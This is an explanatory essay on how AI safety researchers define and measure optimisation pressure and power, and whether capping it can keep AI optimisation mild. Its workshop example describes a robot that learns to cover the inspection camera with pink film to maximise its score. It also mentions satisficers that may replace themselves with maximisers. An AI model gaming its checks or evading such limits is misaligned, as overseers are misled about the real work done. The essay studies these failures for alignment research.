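# Optimisation pressure: how it is defined, and whether it can be bounded to keep AI optimisation mild

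## Optimisation pressure and mild optimisation

Some AI safety researchers want advanced AI systems to optimise mildly, which means doing a task well enough and then stopping, instead of searching for ever more extreme ways to raise their score. The usual example comes from *Mild optimization*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend). An operator asks a very capable AI to paint one car pink. A mild optimiser paints the car and stops, while a maximiser, which always takes the option with the highest expected score, might go on to fill galaxies with pink cars to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

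The galaxies example exaggerates a fairly ordinary engineering worry. Designers rarely manage to write down everything they care about, so the score a system optimises has gaps, and a harder search finds more of them. A system that reliably stopped at "good enough" would be less likely to exploit mistakes in its design. Guaranteeing that it stops there seems to require measuring how hard it optimises and then setting a limit, and neither step has proved easy.

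### Capped scores and thresholds

The obvious fix is to set the agent's utility (the number it tries to maximise) to 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that it gains nothing from a second pink car.

This does not produce mildness, because the agent acts under uncertainty. Its expected utility is the probability that at least one car is pink, which never quite reaches 1. The paint might peel, or the camera that checked the car might be faulty. The agent prefers a plan with a probability of 0.9999 to one with 0.999, however many resources it takes, because the utility function doesn't count resources. It therefore paints extra cars in case the first isn't pink. According to Arbital, if for every plan there is a slightly better one that takes one more erg of energy (a ten-millionth of a joule), the agent will use up all the energy in the universe. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues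 (2016) describe the same failure with paperclips in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A maximiser told to make exactly 1,000 uses every resource it has to make sure that there really are 1,000 and that its sensors have no faults.

A designer could subtract a penalty for energy use from the utility. The agent would then stop when using more energy would add more to the penalty than to the utility, which is an improvement as far as energy goes. But the agent would still maximise utility minus the penalty, and it could use any resource or cause any side effect that the penalty doesn't cover without lowering its score.

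Another repair changes the decision rule instead of the utility function. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected score meets a threshold. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested it for AI. With a threshold of 0.95, our car painter may carry out any plan that gives at least a 95% chance of one pink car. It may now spray the car once and go home, which the maximiser was never permitted to do.

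The rule also permits extreme plans, since a plan with a probability of 0.99999999 clears 0.95 too. The satisficer's choice therefore depends on the order in which it considers plans. The outcome is fine if it considers easy plans first, but Taylor and colleagues point out that it may not. A clever system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips, with 99.9% confidence, might first consider making as many as physics allows, find that this plan passes, and stop searching. A plan to replace itself with a maximiser may also pass.

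### Low impact and small tasks

Mildness is easy to confuse with low impact. Alignment Forum's *low impact* illustrates the latter with the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep overfilling a cauldron, perhaps to be as certain as possible that it is full. A low-impact agent would have a reason to fill the cauldron while changing as little else as possible. One way to build such an agent is to have it predict a few important features of the world, both if it follows its plan and if it does nothing, and to subtract from the plan's score a penalty that grows with the distance between the two predictions.

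An agent can minimise an impact penalty too hard, though. Suppose the task is to build someone a house. Living in the house will change the owner's life and perhaps the local economy, and all of that counts as impact. Taylor and colleagues observe that the system may get a better impact score by building the house and then keeping the owner out of it. A maximiser pushes the penalty to its extreme too, so a subtle flaw in the penalty's definition can cause the same trouble as a flaw in the original goal. We would prefer an agent that gets the impact fairly low and then stops trying to reduce it.

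Mildness alone does not give low impact either. A plan can take little thought and still have enormous consequences. A sufficiently capable system might think first of releasing a self-copying paint machine, and Arbital accepts that a "not actually trying that hard" solution could end with galaxies of pink cars. Limited scope is a separate property because it concerns the goal. Painting one car pink is a small, achievable goal, but the 0.9999 argument shows that an agent can still go to great lengths over it. Arbital recommends combining all these properties in one system, on the grounds that a designer should make each part safe by itself and still assume it has a flaw.

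### A workshop with three ways to paint

Measuring how hard an agent optimises requires a baseline. For example, a workshop robot might learn to paint cars by copying human painters. In 1,000 jobs (the numbers are invented), the painters applied one coat 900 times and two coats 99 times, and once somebody stuck pink film over the lens of the inspection camera. The robot's base distribution is the probability of each option before any optimisation, here 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001.

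The camera scores each job by the share of pink in its picture. One coat gets 0.90, two coats get 0.97 and the film gets 1.00. The first two scores match the share of the car that is really pink, but with the film the true share is 0. The camera score is a proxy, an objective that a system optimises but that only approximates what its designers want.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the informal principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses exams as an example. A good result normally goes with knowledge of the subject, but students with strong enough incentives may cheat, which raises their results without improving their understanding. In the workshop, the camera score matches the car in 999 jobs out of 1,000, but a robot that takes the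 highest camera score delivers a car with no pink paint. In 2020, the discussion forum LessWrong defined mild optimisation as an approach for mitigating this effect.

Bits measure how rare a result is. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposed ranking the outcomes by the agent's own preferences, adding up the base probability of every outcome at least as good as the one achieved, and taking the base-two logarithm of one divided by that sum. Two coats or better has a base probability of 0.1, so a two-coat job counts for about 3.3 bits. The film has a base probability of 0.001 and counts for about 10 bits. Each further bit means that an equally good result would have been half as likely without the optimiser.

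Two other quantities compare whole patterns of behaviour instead of single results. Suppose training raises the probability of the film from 0.001 to 0.05 and lowers the probability of one coat from 0.9 to 0.851. The density ratio is how many times more probable an option has become, which is 50 for the film. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio over all options, weighted by their new probabilities. Here it is only about 0.2 bits, because the film still occurs in just one job in twenty and so has little weight in the average. A tight limit on KL divergence can therefore allow a rare, harmful option to become many times more probable.

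### Power and pressure

Optimisation power, in the sense of the bit count above, is a property of results. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process favours higher-scoring options, which makes it a property of the process, and often it is literally a setting. Karwowski and colleagues train agents with a regularisation term, a counterweight that keeps behaviour from becoming too single-minded. They define pressure as e^(−α), where α is the strength of the counterweight, so their scale runs from 0 to 1. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use a scale without an upper end. Their agent chooses a new distribution over its options so as to maximise

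λ × (expected proxy score) − (KL divergence from the base distribution)

and λ is the pressure. Readings on the two scales are not comparable.

The second definition is easy to try out in the workshop. Maximising this expression, with natural logarithms in the KL term, amounts to multiplying each option's base probability by e^(λ × score) and then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The results for four settings are:

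| Pressure λ | Average camera score | Average share of the car that is pink | Probability of film over the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 17% |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 99% |

The camera score rises with each row of the table, while the car gets slightly pinker at first and then stops being pink. Karwowski and colleagues looked for this rise and fall in true reward in small simulated worlds, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems, using randomly drawn true rewards and proxies at varying distances from them. A drop occurred in 19.3% of their experiments. That figure depends a good deal on which worlds and rewards they sampled, so it is better evidence that the effect is common than of how often a real system would show it.

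The same pressure can produce different amounts of power, and an outcome can score high on power without any pressure. If we remove the film from the workshop and leave λ at 300, the robot almost always applies two coats, which counts as about 3.3 bits, down from about 10 with the film available. If we set λ to 0, no optimiser favours pinker pictures, but one job in 1,000 will still end with film on the lens by chance, and that job counts as 10 bits.

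The literature uses the terms "optimisation pressure" and "optimisation power" loosely. A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's post distinguishes power from effort, "which we sometimes call pressure", with effort meaning something like the amount of computation a search uses. Taylor and colleagues likewise use "optimization pressure" for the search depth of a chess program. Arbital uses both "pressure" and "power" without distinguishing them.

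### What to count, and whether to cap it

The term "mild optimisation" comes from the Arbital article and from the 2016 research agenda by Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment organisation. Arbital also lists more than a dozen alternative names, including "soft optimization", which is still in use. The seventh of the agenda's eight open problems is mild optimisation, or how to design systems that don't optimise more than they have to. Taylor and colleagues gave a few examples of makeshift methods that already worked in practice. Engineers stop training early so that a model doesn't fit its training data too closely, and game designers limit how far ahead a chess program searches so that people can enjoy playing against it. Many AI systems of the time were mild simply because they were weak, and this mildness disappears as systems improve.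 Taylor and colleagues wrote that a general penalty on optimising too hard was out of reach because "it is not yet clear how to measure optimization".

There is some theoretical reason to think a right amount of pressure exists. Marklund and colleagues study an agent with a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes. They prove that, under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable maximiser of this kind does catastrophically badly unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The basic proof makes the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but they extend the result to a case where outcomes come in clusters of equal value. They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which states that however few bits of information the designers can convey, there is some proxy and some positive λ with which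 the agent does better than the best policy chosen in ignorance. The theorem requires that some of the policies that look equally good to an ignorant agent may turn out better than others.

A good setting can exist without anyone knowing where it is. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point for general-purpose AI in advance, because nobody has a mathematical description of the gap between what developers intend and what training produces. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues have a stopping rule that provably avoids the drop, but it applies to decision problems in which the distance between two reward functions can be expressed as an angle. The two positions are compatible, because a limit on pressure can come with a guarantee when somebody knows enough about the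 error in the proxy, and nobody has that knowledge for the systems that most worry Maier and colleagues.

Even with the right number, we would need to know what it applies to. The λ in the workshop governs a single choice among three methods, but a capable agent can optimise elsewhere. It might install a thermostat, which holds part of the world at a chosen value. It might pick the top-ranked candidate at some small step in its own thinking where a random good one would have been enough, or it might build a second AI to do the job. According to Arbital, building a hard optimiser should not count as mild, even if it takes the first agent almost no effort, but building one that is itself mild to the same degree perhaps could. A usable limit therefore requires knowing what must be counted as optimisation and whether anyone can cap the total.

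## A driver reaching the airport: optimisation counted in bits

Yudkowsky's way of counting optimisation in bits grew out of a puzzle about prediction. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines visiting a distant city, where a friend offers to drive him to the airport. He doesn't know the neighbourhood, so he can't predict which way the car will go at any junction. Yet he can predict before he gets in that it will reach the airport, and he would predict the same if the friend lived across town and took different roads.

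We usually predict an outcome by working through the steps that lead to it. To say where the planets will be in ten years, an astronomer starts from where they are now and runs a model forward. The passenger can predict that he will reach the airport without knowing where the drive starts. He only has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get there. Similarly, Yudkowsky can't predict Garry Kasparov's next move any better than a weaker grandmaster's, so his belief that Kasparov is the better player amounts to a prediction about who will win.

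Unpredictable steps with a predictable end don't prove that anything is steering. A reader of LessWrong's rerun of the essay pointed out that nobody can predict one toss of a fair coin, but anyone can predict that a long run of tosses will come out close to half heads, and the coin is presumably not an intelligent optimiser. Without an optimiser, 1,000 tosses still give between 450 and 550 heads about 99.9% of the time, whereas a car without a competent driver hardly ever ends up at the airport. Yudkowsky's measure quantifies that difference.

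### Twenty bits or four

Written as a formula, the bit count from the workshop is

optimisation power = −log₂ (base probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose a drive can end at any of 2²⁰ places in the city (a little over a million), all equally likely without the driver, and one of them is the airport. Reaching the airport then has a base probability of one in 2²⁰, so it scores 20 bits. If the car only gets to the 1,024th best endpoint, perhaps a street near the terminal, then one endpoint in 1,024 is at least as good and the drive scores 10 bits. Because the score is logarithmic, dropping from 20 bits to 10 means that chance would do at least as well about a thousand times more often.

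But cars don't end up on random doorsteps. Main roads lead to airports, and a driver who turned at random but kept to the main roads might finish at the airport one time in 16. Against that base distribution, the same friend driving the same streets scores 4 bits. Other baselines give other scores:

| What the base distribution assumes | Base probability of arrival | Score for arriving |
|---|---|---|
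| Every endpoint is equally likely | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 bits |
| A random driver keeps to the main roads | 1 in 16 | 4 bits |
| The friend stays at home and the passenger calls a taxi | 15 in 16 | 0.1 bits |
| The friend drives, as the passenger expects | 99 in 100 | 0.01 bits |

The last row uses the passenger's actual expectations, and the friend gets almost no credit because the passenger already trusts him. A base distribution therefore has to leave the friend out and account for what would happen instead. If the passenger would take a taxi, the friend has added very little. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (LessWrong user mattmacdermott, 2023) allows the baseline to describe what we expect either if we don't act or after some default action. These two baselines can differ as much as the rows of the table do.

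A reader of that post argued that finding the right default "is the entire problem, basically". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a sensible base distribution would reflect this. But to write one down, we must already know which tasks are hard in which places, which is close to what we wanted to use the measure to find out.

The score depends on the choice of baseline, which is easy to overlook. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* points out that calling an optimiser's target "small" implicitly assumes that all outcomes are equally likely. Under that assumption, the score even depends on how finely the map is divided. If we split every endpoint except the airport into 16 parking spaces and count each space as equally likely, arrival goes up from 20 bits to 24, although the driving hasn't changed. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power*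 made a similar complaint that the number seemed to depend on the size of the problem space more than on anything else. Using probabilities instead of counts fixes the parking-space problem, because splitting an endpoint then splits its probability and leaves the airport's unchanged, but somebody still has to supply the probabilities.

For physical objects, the number of bits varies enormously with the choice of alternatives. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, compares a Toyota Corolla with all the ways of arranging its roughly 10²⁹ atoms, almost none of which are cars, and also with the few thousand cars we would get by shuffling the parts of its air conditioner. The Corolla beats nearly all the alternatives in both comparisons, but it gets an astronomical number of bits in the first and perhaps a dozen in the second.

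### Luck, solved games and exhaustive search

Luck counts in full, as it did when film ended up on the lens by chance. A hopeless friend who turns at random and arrives by accident still scores 20 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* offers a partial remedy, which is to score the action instead of the result by averaging over everything the action might lead to:

OP(a) = Σ pₐ(x) × OP(x)

Here OP(x) is the score of outcome x and pₐ(x) is the probability of x given action a. With a million equally likely endpoints, the random driver averages about 1.4 bits and a reliable driver nearly 20. The random driver's average is above zero because every endpoint except the worst has a positive score.

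Yudkowsky also treats a high score as evidence that an optimiser was at work. A commenter compared this to a well-known misuse of p-values. If we know in advance that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 times. In the same way, stopping a few streets short of the terminal is evidence that the driver isn't a friend who knows the way. I think the commenter is right that inferring an optimiser requires comparing how probable the exact outcome is with and without one. The score still measures how rare the result was.

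Another commenter argued that checkers seems to require no optimisation power, because researchers had recently built a program that plays it provably correctly, and the program runs mechanically. The reply was that this confuses power with impressiveness. Perfect play is as rare as before compared with random legal moves. *Measuring Optimization Power* attributes the confusion to people judging a solution against what comes to mind easily, so an "obvious" solution seems to count for nothing even if a chimpanzee would never find it. Similarly, a satnav makes the trip to the airport less impressive, but the trip still counts as 20 bits of optimisation.

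A more serious problem is that the measure ignores time and computing resources. A friend who drives straight to the airport scores 20 bits, and so does one who spends a month trying every street in the city. A commenter under *Optimization* wrote that if we ignore the number of attempts, time and resources, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Stuart Armstrong addressed this objection in the discussion of his post *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), arguing that the score applies to a particular system, including its hardware and power supply, and to what that system actually achieves. An AI that will be smashed after a year unless it produces something therefore scores zero if it spends the year on an exhaustive search that doesn't finish. His critic largely accepted this, but added that somebody must then specify the time limit, because the same search gets different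 scores after ten minutes and after ten years.

Yudkowsky responds by separating optimisation power from efficiency. He suggests measuring intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. By that standard he calls evolution stupid, even though it produced butterflies, which human engineers can't yet build.

Armstrong's reply doesn't help with another commenter's example from the same discussion, which compares two tasks. In one, a system receives two numbers and must find a third that, added to the first, gives the second. In the other, it receives a logical formula and must find a combination of true and false values that makes the formula true. We can set up both tasks so that exactly one answer in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is correct, which means a solver scores 1,000 bits on either. But the first task is subtraction, which a pocket calculator can do, while nobody knows a method that reliably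 solves the second in a reasonable time. A deadline would show which task the solver can finish, but the score for finishing would be the same. The bits measure how rare the answer is, which can have very little to do with how much work it took to find.

### Small improvements and invented targets

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Armstrong raised the case of an AI that finds a solution ten thousand bits harder to reach than the human one but only slightly better, and he thought such an AI was nothing to fear. Readers replied that in some problems, much more optimisation can add only a little value. For example, if half of all solutions have a value of at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

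The reverse case, where a few bits have large consequences, matters more for safety. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and whose setting nobody knows. If both positions are equally likely, forcing the switch into one of them counts as a single bit. The research group Dovetail makes the general point in *Order-theoretic optimization* that an ordering of states is enough to tell whether a system is moving towards better ones, but comparing how strongly two systems optimise usually also requires a probability measure or a utility function.

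We could also cheat by choosing the target afterwards. If the car stops in a cul-de-sac, we can declare that the driver wanted to stop exactly there and credit him with 20 bits. The economist Robin Hanson commented under *Optimization* that, without some limit on which preferences we consider, we might explain any behaviour as the optimisation of something.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to count the bits needed to describe the goal as well. If a driver makes ten trips from ten different houses, and each trip could end at any of 2²⁰ places, listing the endpoints takes 200 bits. If every trip ends at the airport, naming the airport once takes 20 bits, and adding that the driver always goes there still saves nearly 180 bits. If the trips end in ten unrelated places, we have to name a new "goal" each time, so calling the driver an optimiser saves nothing. He added that most things worth calling optimisers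 keep the same preferences long enough to be observed repeatedly.

*What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) objects that this is just ordinary Bayesian inference applied to a vague phenomenon, and that it wouldn't help anyone track the pace of AI development. The objection seems fair, but it is less of a problem for a designer who wants to cap a system that has an explicit score, because the target is then known in advance, though the base distribution is not.

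### Counting how much better

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a measure that uses utilities instead of ranks. The intuition is that achieving the second best of three outcomes should count for more when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst.

The difficulty is that utilities have no natural unit or zero. In the standard theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, much as a temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A sensible measure shouldn't change either. The post therefore counts utility from the worst outcome upwards and asks what share of the base distribution's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as x:

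OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u_min) over outcomes y at least as good as x ÷ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u_min) over all y ]

where p is the base distribution, u is utility and u_min is the utility of the worst outcome.

To apply this formula to the driver, suppose the airport has utility 10, a railway station with trains to the airport has 5 and everywhere else has 0, with base probabilities of 1/16, 3/16 and 12/16. The airport supplies 40% of the expected utility, so arriving there scores 1.3 bits. Arriving at the station scores zero, because the station and the airport together supply all of the expected utility. When there are only three outcomes, the second best always scores zero, however good it is, so the formula doesn't match the intuition that inspired it.

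The post identifies a different flaw, which is that the score depends on the worst outcome even when that outcome can't happen. If we add a plunge into the river, with utility −1,000 and probability zero, the score for the airport moves from 1.3 bits to 4.0. (According to the post, an addition like this can make the score arbitrarily low. With the formula above, the score instead approaches the ordinary rank-based count, which is 4 bits here. Either way, an impossible event has changed it.)

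John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connects utility with bits by another route. To optimise a system, on his account, is to reduce the number of bits it takes to describe the system's state in a particular code. An efficient code gives short descriptions to states that its underlying model treats as probable, so that a state with model probability q takes −log₂ q bits. Wentworth builds the model out of the utility function. In the base-two version that *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses,

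q(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u(y) over all outcomes y

An outcome x then takes log₂ Z − u(x) bits to describe. Since Z doesn't depend on what the agent does, the action with the highest expected utility also has the shortest expected description. That expected length is the entropy of the outcome (how unpredictable it is) plus the KL divergence of the actual distribution from the model. An agent can therefore shorten the description by making the outcome more predictable or by making the world more like the model. Because the model represents the goal, this KL divergence is different from the divergence from a base distribution.

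The equivalence is exact, but it doesn't give us a usable count. The difference in bits between two actions equals the difference in their expected utilities, as mattmacdermott points out, so rescaling the utilities rescales the bits. If we give arrival a utility of 10 and every other endpoint 0, arriving shortens the description by 10 bits. With a utility of 20, it saves 20 bits, although nothing about the driver or his preferences has changed. Someone has to choose the scale of u, which works like the pressure setting λ in the workshop, since a larger scale concentrates the model more sharply on the best outcomes.

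### Six requirements and what they leave

The sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), sets out criteria for a good measure and checks the candidates against them. It also adds two proposals. One adapts an idea Alex Altair published in 2012, and divides the gain in expected utility by the size of the expected utility before the action. An improvement from 1 to 2 scores 1. If we add 9 to every utility, the same improvement is from 10 to 11 and scores 0.1, so the measure depends on where we set the zero of the utility scale, which is arbitrary.

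The other proposal comes from the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. He starts with a measure of disturbance that ignores goals, here KL divergence, and defines optimisation as the least disturbance that would have been enough for a result at least this good:

OP = the minimum of KL(p ‖ p′) over all distributions p′ with at least the expected utility achieved

A driver who also knocks over every road sign on the way gets no extra credit. A matching negative term covers actions that make things worse. The order of the two distributions affects the score. Garrabrant's version averages over the base distribution p. If a random driver arrives one time in 16, a friend who arrives 99% of the time scores 5.9 bits and one who is certain to arrive scores infinity. Averaging over the new distribution instead gives 3.9 and 4 bits. The 4 bits for certain arrival match the rank count. This is consistent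 with a remark in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* that drawing samples until one lands in a target set gives a KL divergence equal to the negative log probability of the set.

The sequel reports these results for the four measures:

| Requirement | Rank count (Yudkowsky) | Utility share | Altair | Garrabrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes in the inputs change the score only slightly | no | no | yes | yes |
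| Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The score is zero if expected utility stays the same | no | no | yes | yes |
| Higher expected utility always gives a higher score | no | no | yes | yes |
| The score of a gamble is the average of the scores of its parts | yes | yes | yes | no |

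The rank count fails the fifth requirement. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. An action that always produces the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that produces the best or the worst with equal probability has an expected utility of only 2, but averages 0.79 bits. The gamble scores higher because the best outcome is rare, and the rank count doesn't take into account that the middle one is nearly as good.

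Some measures satisfy all six requirements, if we leave aside agents that are indifferent between all outcomes. The sequel proves that these are exactly the measures that rescale the agent's utility function in some continuous way, shift it so that the base distribution has an expected utility of zero, and give the expected utility of the action. The proof relies heavily on the last requirement, which forces the score to be an average of numbers attached to single outcomes. The fifth then forces those numbers to rank every gamble as the utilities do. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in unit and zero, and the fourth requirement fixes the zero.

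One measure that passes is the gain in expected utility divided by the difference between the best and worst utilities. A driver who raises the probability of arrival from 1/16 to certainty would score 15/16. But the score shows only that the driver did well by his own standards, which we could have said without a theory of optimisation.

The sequel has a seventh, informal requirement, that a measure be "interesting and not weird", which is the one that clashes with the others. Its introduction says that the requirements can't all hold together, but this claims slightly more than the theorem proves, because a cleverly chosen rescaling might still be interesting. The post calls the result "moderately strong evidence" against such a measure. It suggests dropping the sixth requirement, which would allow Garrabrant's proposal. It also mentions Altair's view that optimisation should rest on preference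 orderings alone. On that view, several requirements no longer serve a purpose, and Yudkowsky's rank count looks better than the table suggests.

### A cap of ten bits

The sequel raises the possibility that the search for a measure needs a clear use to guide it. One such use is limiting an AI system. For example, a cap of 10 bits on the rank count would forbid any result that a random draw from the base distribution has less than a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching or beating.

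In a favourable case this is what we want. In the workshop, covering the camera with film counted for about 10 bits and two coats of paint for 3.3, so a cap of 5 bits would have separated them. The cap would have worked because the harmful option had the highest camera score and was also rare. If the film had scored 0.95, between one coat and two, an outcome at least that good would have a base probability of 0.1, and the film would count for only 3.3 bits even though painters almost never use it. The cap limits how rare it is to score at least that well, so a strange outcome with a middling score can pass.

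The right cap also depends on the baseline, so a number chosen before the baseline is settled doesn't yet limit anything. If the baseline is a million equally likely endpoints, a 10-bit cap stops the car a few streets from the terminal and the passenger misses his flight. If the baseline is a random driver on the main roads, the same cap lets the car reach the airport with 6 bits to spare.

The cap also cannot hold with certainty, because a robot that merely copied the base distribution might exceed it by luck about once in 1,024 jobs. Capping the average instead would allow for luck, but it would also let an agent aim for 20 bits half the time and accept the worst outcome the other half.

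A low score doesn't mean low stakes either, as the one-bit switch shows. The count covers only what the agent's preferences rank. If the friend ranks only endpoints, driving along the pavement scores the same as driving along the road. Similarly, forcing the switch into position must release a little waste heat somewhere. *Measuring Optimization Power* treats this as typical, since optimisation puts order into the things an agent cares about and moves disorder into the things it doesn't.

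The cap also doesn't limit how much the agent searches. An agent could simulate every route through the city before choosing a 10-bit endpoint. It might need extra computation to stay under the cap, because it has to estimate how often chance would have done as well. If it is instructed to be as sure as possible of staying under 10 bits, it has the same reason to keep checking as the car painter who wanted another decimal place of certainty. Yet a pocket calculator that correctly subtracts two 1,000-digit binary numbers exceeds the cap by about 990 bits.

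## A bottle cap and a thermostat

We count bits by comparing what happened with what would have happened without some object. We can do this even for objects that hardly anyone would call optimisers. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan used the example of a water bottle's cap, which Abram Demski came up with when the two were talking.

Suppose a half-litre bottle of water stands in a room of 50 cubic metres, and that without a cap all the water would evaporate and spread evenly through the air. Each molecule would then have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being inside the bottle at any moment, so each molecule kept inside counts for about 16.6 bits. Half a litre of water contains about 1.7 × 10²⁵ molecules. If we treat them as independent, the cap scores about 3 × 10²⁶ bits, compared with 20 for the friend who drives to the airport.

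Filan thinks the cap optimises nothing. It is a rigid object, and somebody who wanted water to stay in bottles designed it that way. Yudkowsky's requirement that a goal should shorten the description of a system excludes the cap, because describing its shape takes fewer words than describing it in terms of a goal. But Filan is uneasy about relying on this requirement, because anyone with a program's source code can predict its behaviour without mentioning goals, and some programs surely do optimise.

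Filan's other example, his liver, is harder to dismiss. If it stopped working, he would die and earn nothing. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make him much richer. Compared with no liver, or one that behaves at random, it looks like an excellent optimiser of his bank balance, though it is more natural to say that it breaks down toxins and makes proteins and digestive chemicals.

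A reader suggested that the cap and the liver are at least downstream of optimisers (the designers and evolution), and that the comparison detects this. Filan replied that by the same reasoning, natural selection would be downstream of an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns. The reader added that the optimiser must also be among the causes of the object, which rules out the hotel example but probably not every similar case. Another reader imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing arms, which, unlike an ordinary cap, would stay on even if people tried hard to remove it. On this view, an optimiser is something that still gets its result in a wide range of circumstances.

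Filan wants a definition that refers to the algorithm inside a system, so that a developer could find an unintended optimiser by reading the code instead of running it. Looking back on his post, he wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had produced such a definition.

### A ball in a valley

Alex Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* also relies on a wide range of circumstances. An optimising system is a physically closed system that contains both whatever does the optimising and whatever it acts on. It tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from a broad set of starting points, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way.

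By this definition, a ball in a valley is an optimising system. Wherever it starts on the slopes, it rolls down and stops at the bottom. If somebody kicks it halfway up the side, it rolls back. Nothing in the valley represents a goal, but the definition doesn't require one. A hard enough kick sends the ball over the ridge into the next valley, where it stays.

If a robot fetches the ball whenever it leaves the valley, the ball, valley and robot together form an optimising system with a much broader basin, because the ball returns from neighbouring valleys too. A different program could make the robot carry the ball to a hilltop, whereas the valley alone can only collect balls at the bottom.

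The capped bottle doesn't qualify because, although its water occupies a small set of configurations, there is no broad basin around them. If we pour the water onto the floor and screw the cap back on, nothing brings the water back. Flint claims that the definition resolves Filan's difficult cases, and it does resolve the case of the bottle cap.

It is less clear how small the target has to be. A reader pointed out that a target with one configuration fewer than the whole space is still smaller, and wondered whether to use the ratio of their sizes. Using the ratio would bring back the bit count, which needs a base distribution.

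The research group Dovetail acknowledges in *Defining optimization* that no formal definition is generally accepted. Most proposed definitions count every system with an attractor as an optimiser. An attractor is a state or set of states that a system settles into from a range of starting points, like the bottom of the valley. Counting all these systems seems too generous, because people care about optimisation when it is surprising or impressive. Dovetail nevertheless accepts that attractors are optimisers, and says the more interesting ones are those we call agents. The bottle cap stays on Dovetail's list of difficult cases, because adding one small object drastically reduces the number of places the water can go.

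That choice seems sensible for a theory, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to limit how much an AI optimises. If the limit covers everything with an attractor, every ball the agent leaves in a valley counts towards it. If the limit covers only agents, we need to decide what counts as an agent, and many devices fall somewhere between a ball in a valley and a robot.

### How a thermostat holds a temperature

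A thermostat is one of these devices. Suppose the temperature of a room drifts anywhere between 10 and 30 °C, and we install a thermostat that controls an air conditioner capable of both heating and cooling. We set it to 20 °C. It then repeats the following steps:

1. A sensor measures the temperature, say 19.4 °C.
2. The thermostat compares this reading with the set temperature.
3. If the reading is below 19.5 °C, it turns on the heating. If it is above 20.5 °C, it turns on the cooling.
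4. The air conditioner changes the temperature of the room.
5. The sensor measures again, and once the reading is back at 20 °C, the air conditioner switches off.

Engineers call this negative feedback, because a deviation in one direction triggers an action in the other. The thermostat turns the heating on whatever made the room cold, whether an open window or a cold night. It doesn't predict the temperature an hour ahead or compare possible heating schedules.

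In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd describe feedback control as estimation, decision and actuation, which here correspond to the sensor, the comparison and the air conditioner. They call control without the estimation step open-loop, and give a throttle and a hand brake as examples. A heater on a timer is also open-loop, because it comes on at seven every morning however warm the room is.

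The room and its thermostat are an optimising system under Flint's definition. The basin is every temperature from which the air conditioner can return the room to the target, which is a band one degree wide.

### Four bits an hour

Suppose that without the thermostat, every temperature in the 20-degree range is equally likely. The room then has a 1/20 chance of being in the right one-degree band, so a temperature inside the band counts as log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of optimisation.

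But the thermostat keeps working. If hourly readings are independent, the uncontrolled room has a (1/20)¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of being in the band 1,000 times in a row, so the thermostat scores over 4,300 bits in about six weeks. It passes the driver's 20 bits during the fifth hour. A 20-bit plan might take a passenger to the airport or shut down a power station.

Independence makes the total too high, since a room that is at 20 °C now will probably be near 20 °C in an hour. For readings that depend on each other, we have to use the probability of each one given those before it. The total then depends heavily on what we assume:

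| What we count over 1,000 hours | Bits |
|---|---|
| One reading, at the end | 4.3 |
| Hourly readings, if an uncontrolled room in the band has a 90% chance of still being there an hour later | 156 |
| Hourly readings, all independent | 4,322 |
| Readings every minute, if we wrongly treat those as independent too | about 259,000 |

Even the careful figure of 156 bits grows for as long as the thermostat runs, and a hundred similar rooms whose temperatures drift independently would give a hundred times the total. The total therefore mostly measures how many devices there are and how long they have run. Ordinary appliances would exceed a limit on total bits long before a short, dangerous plan did.

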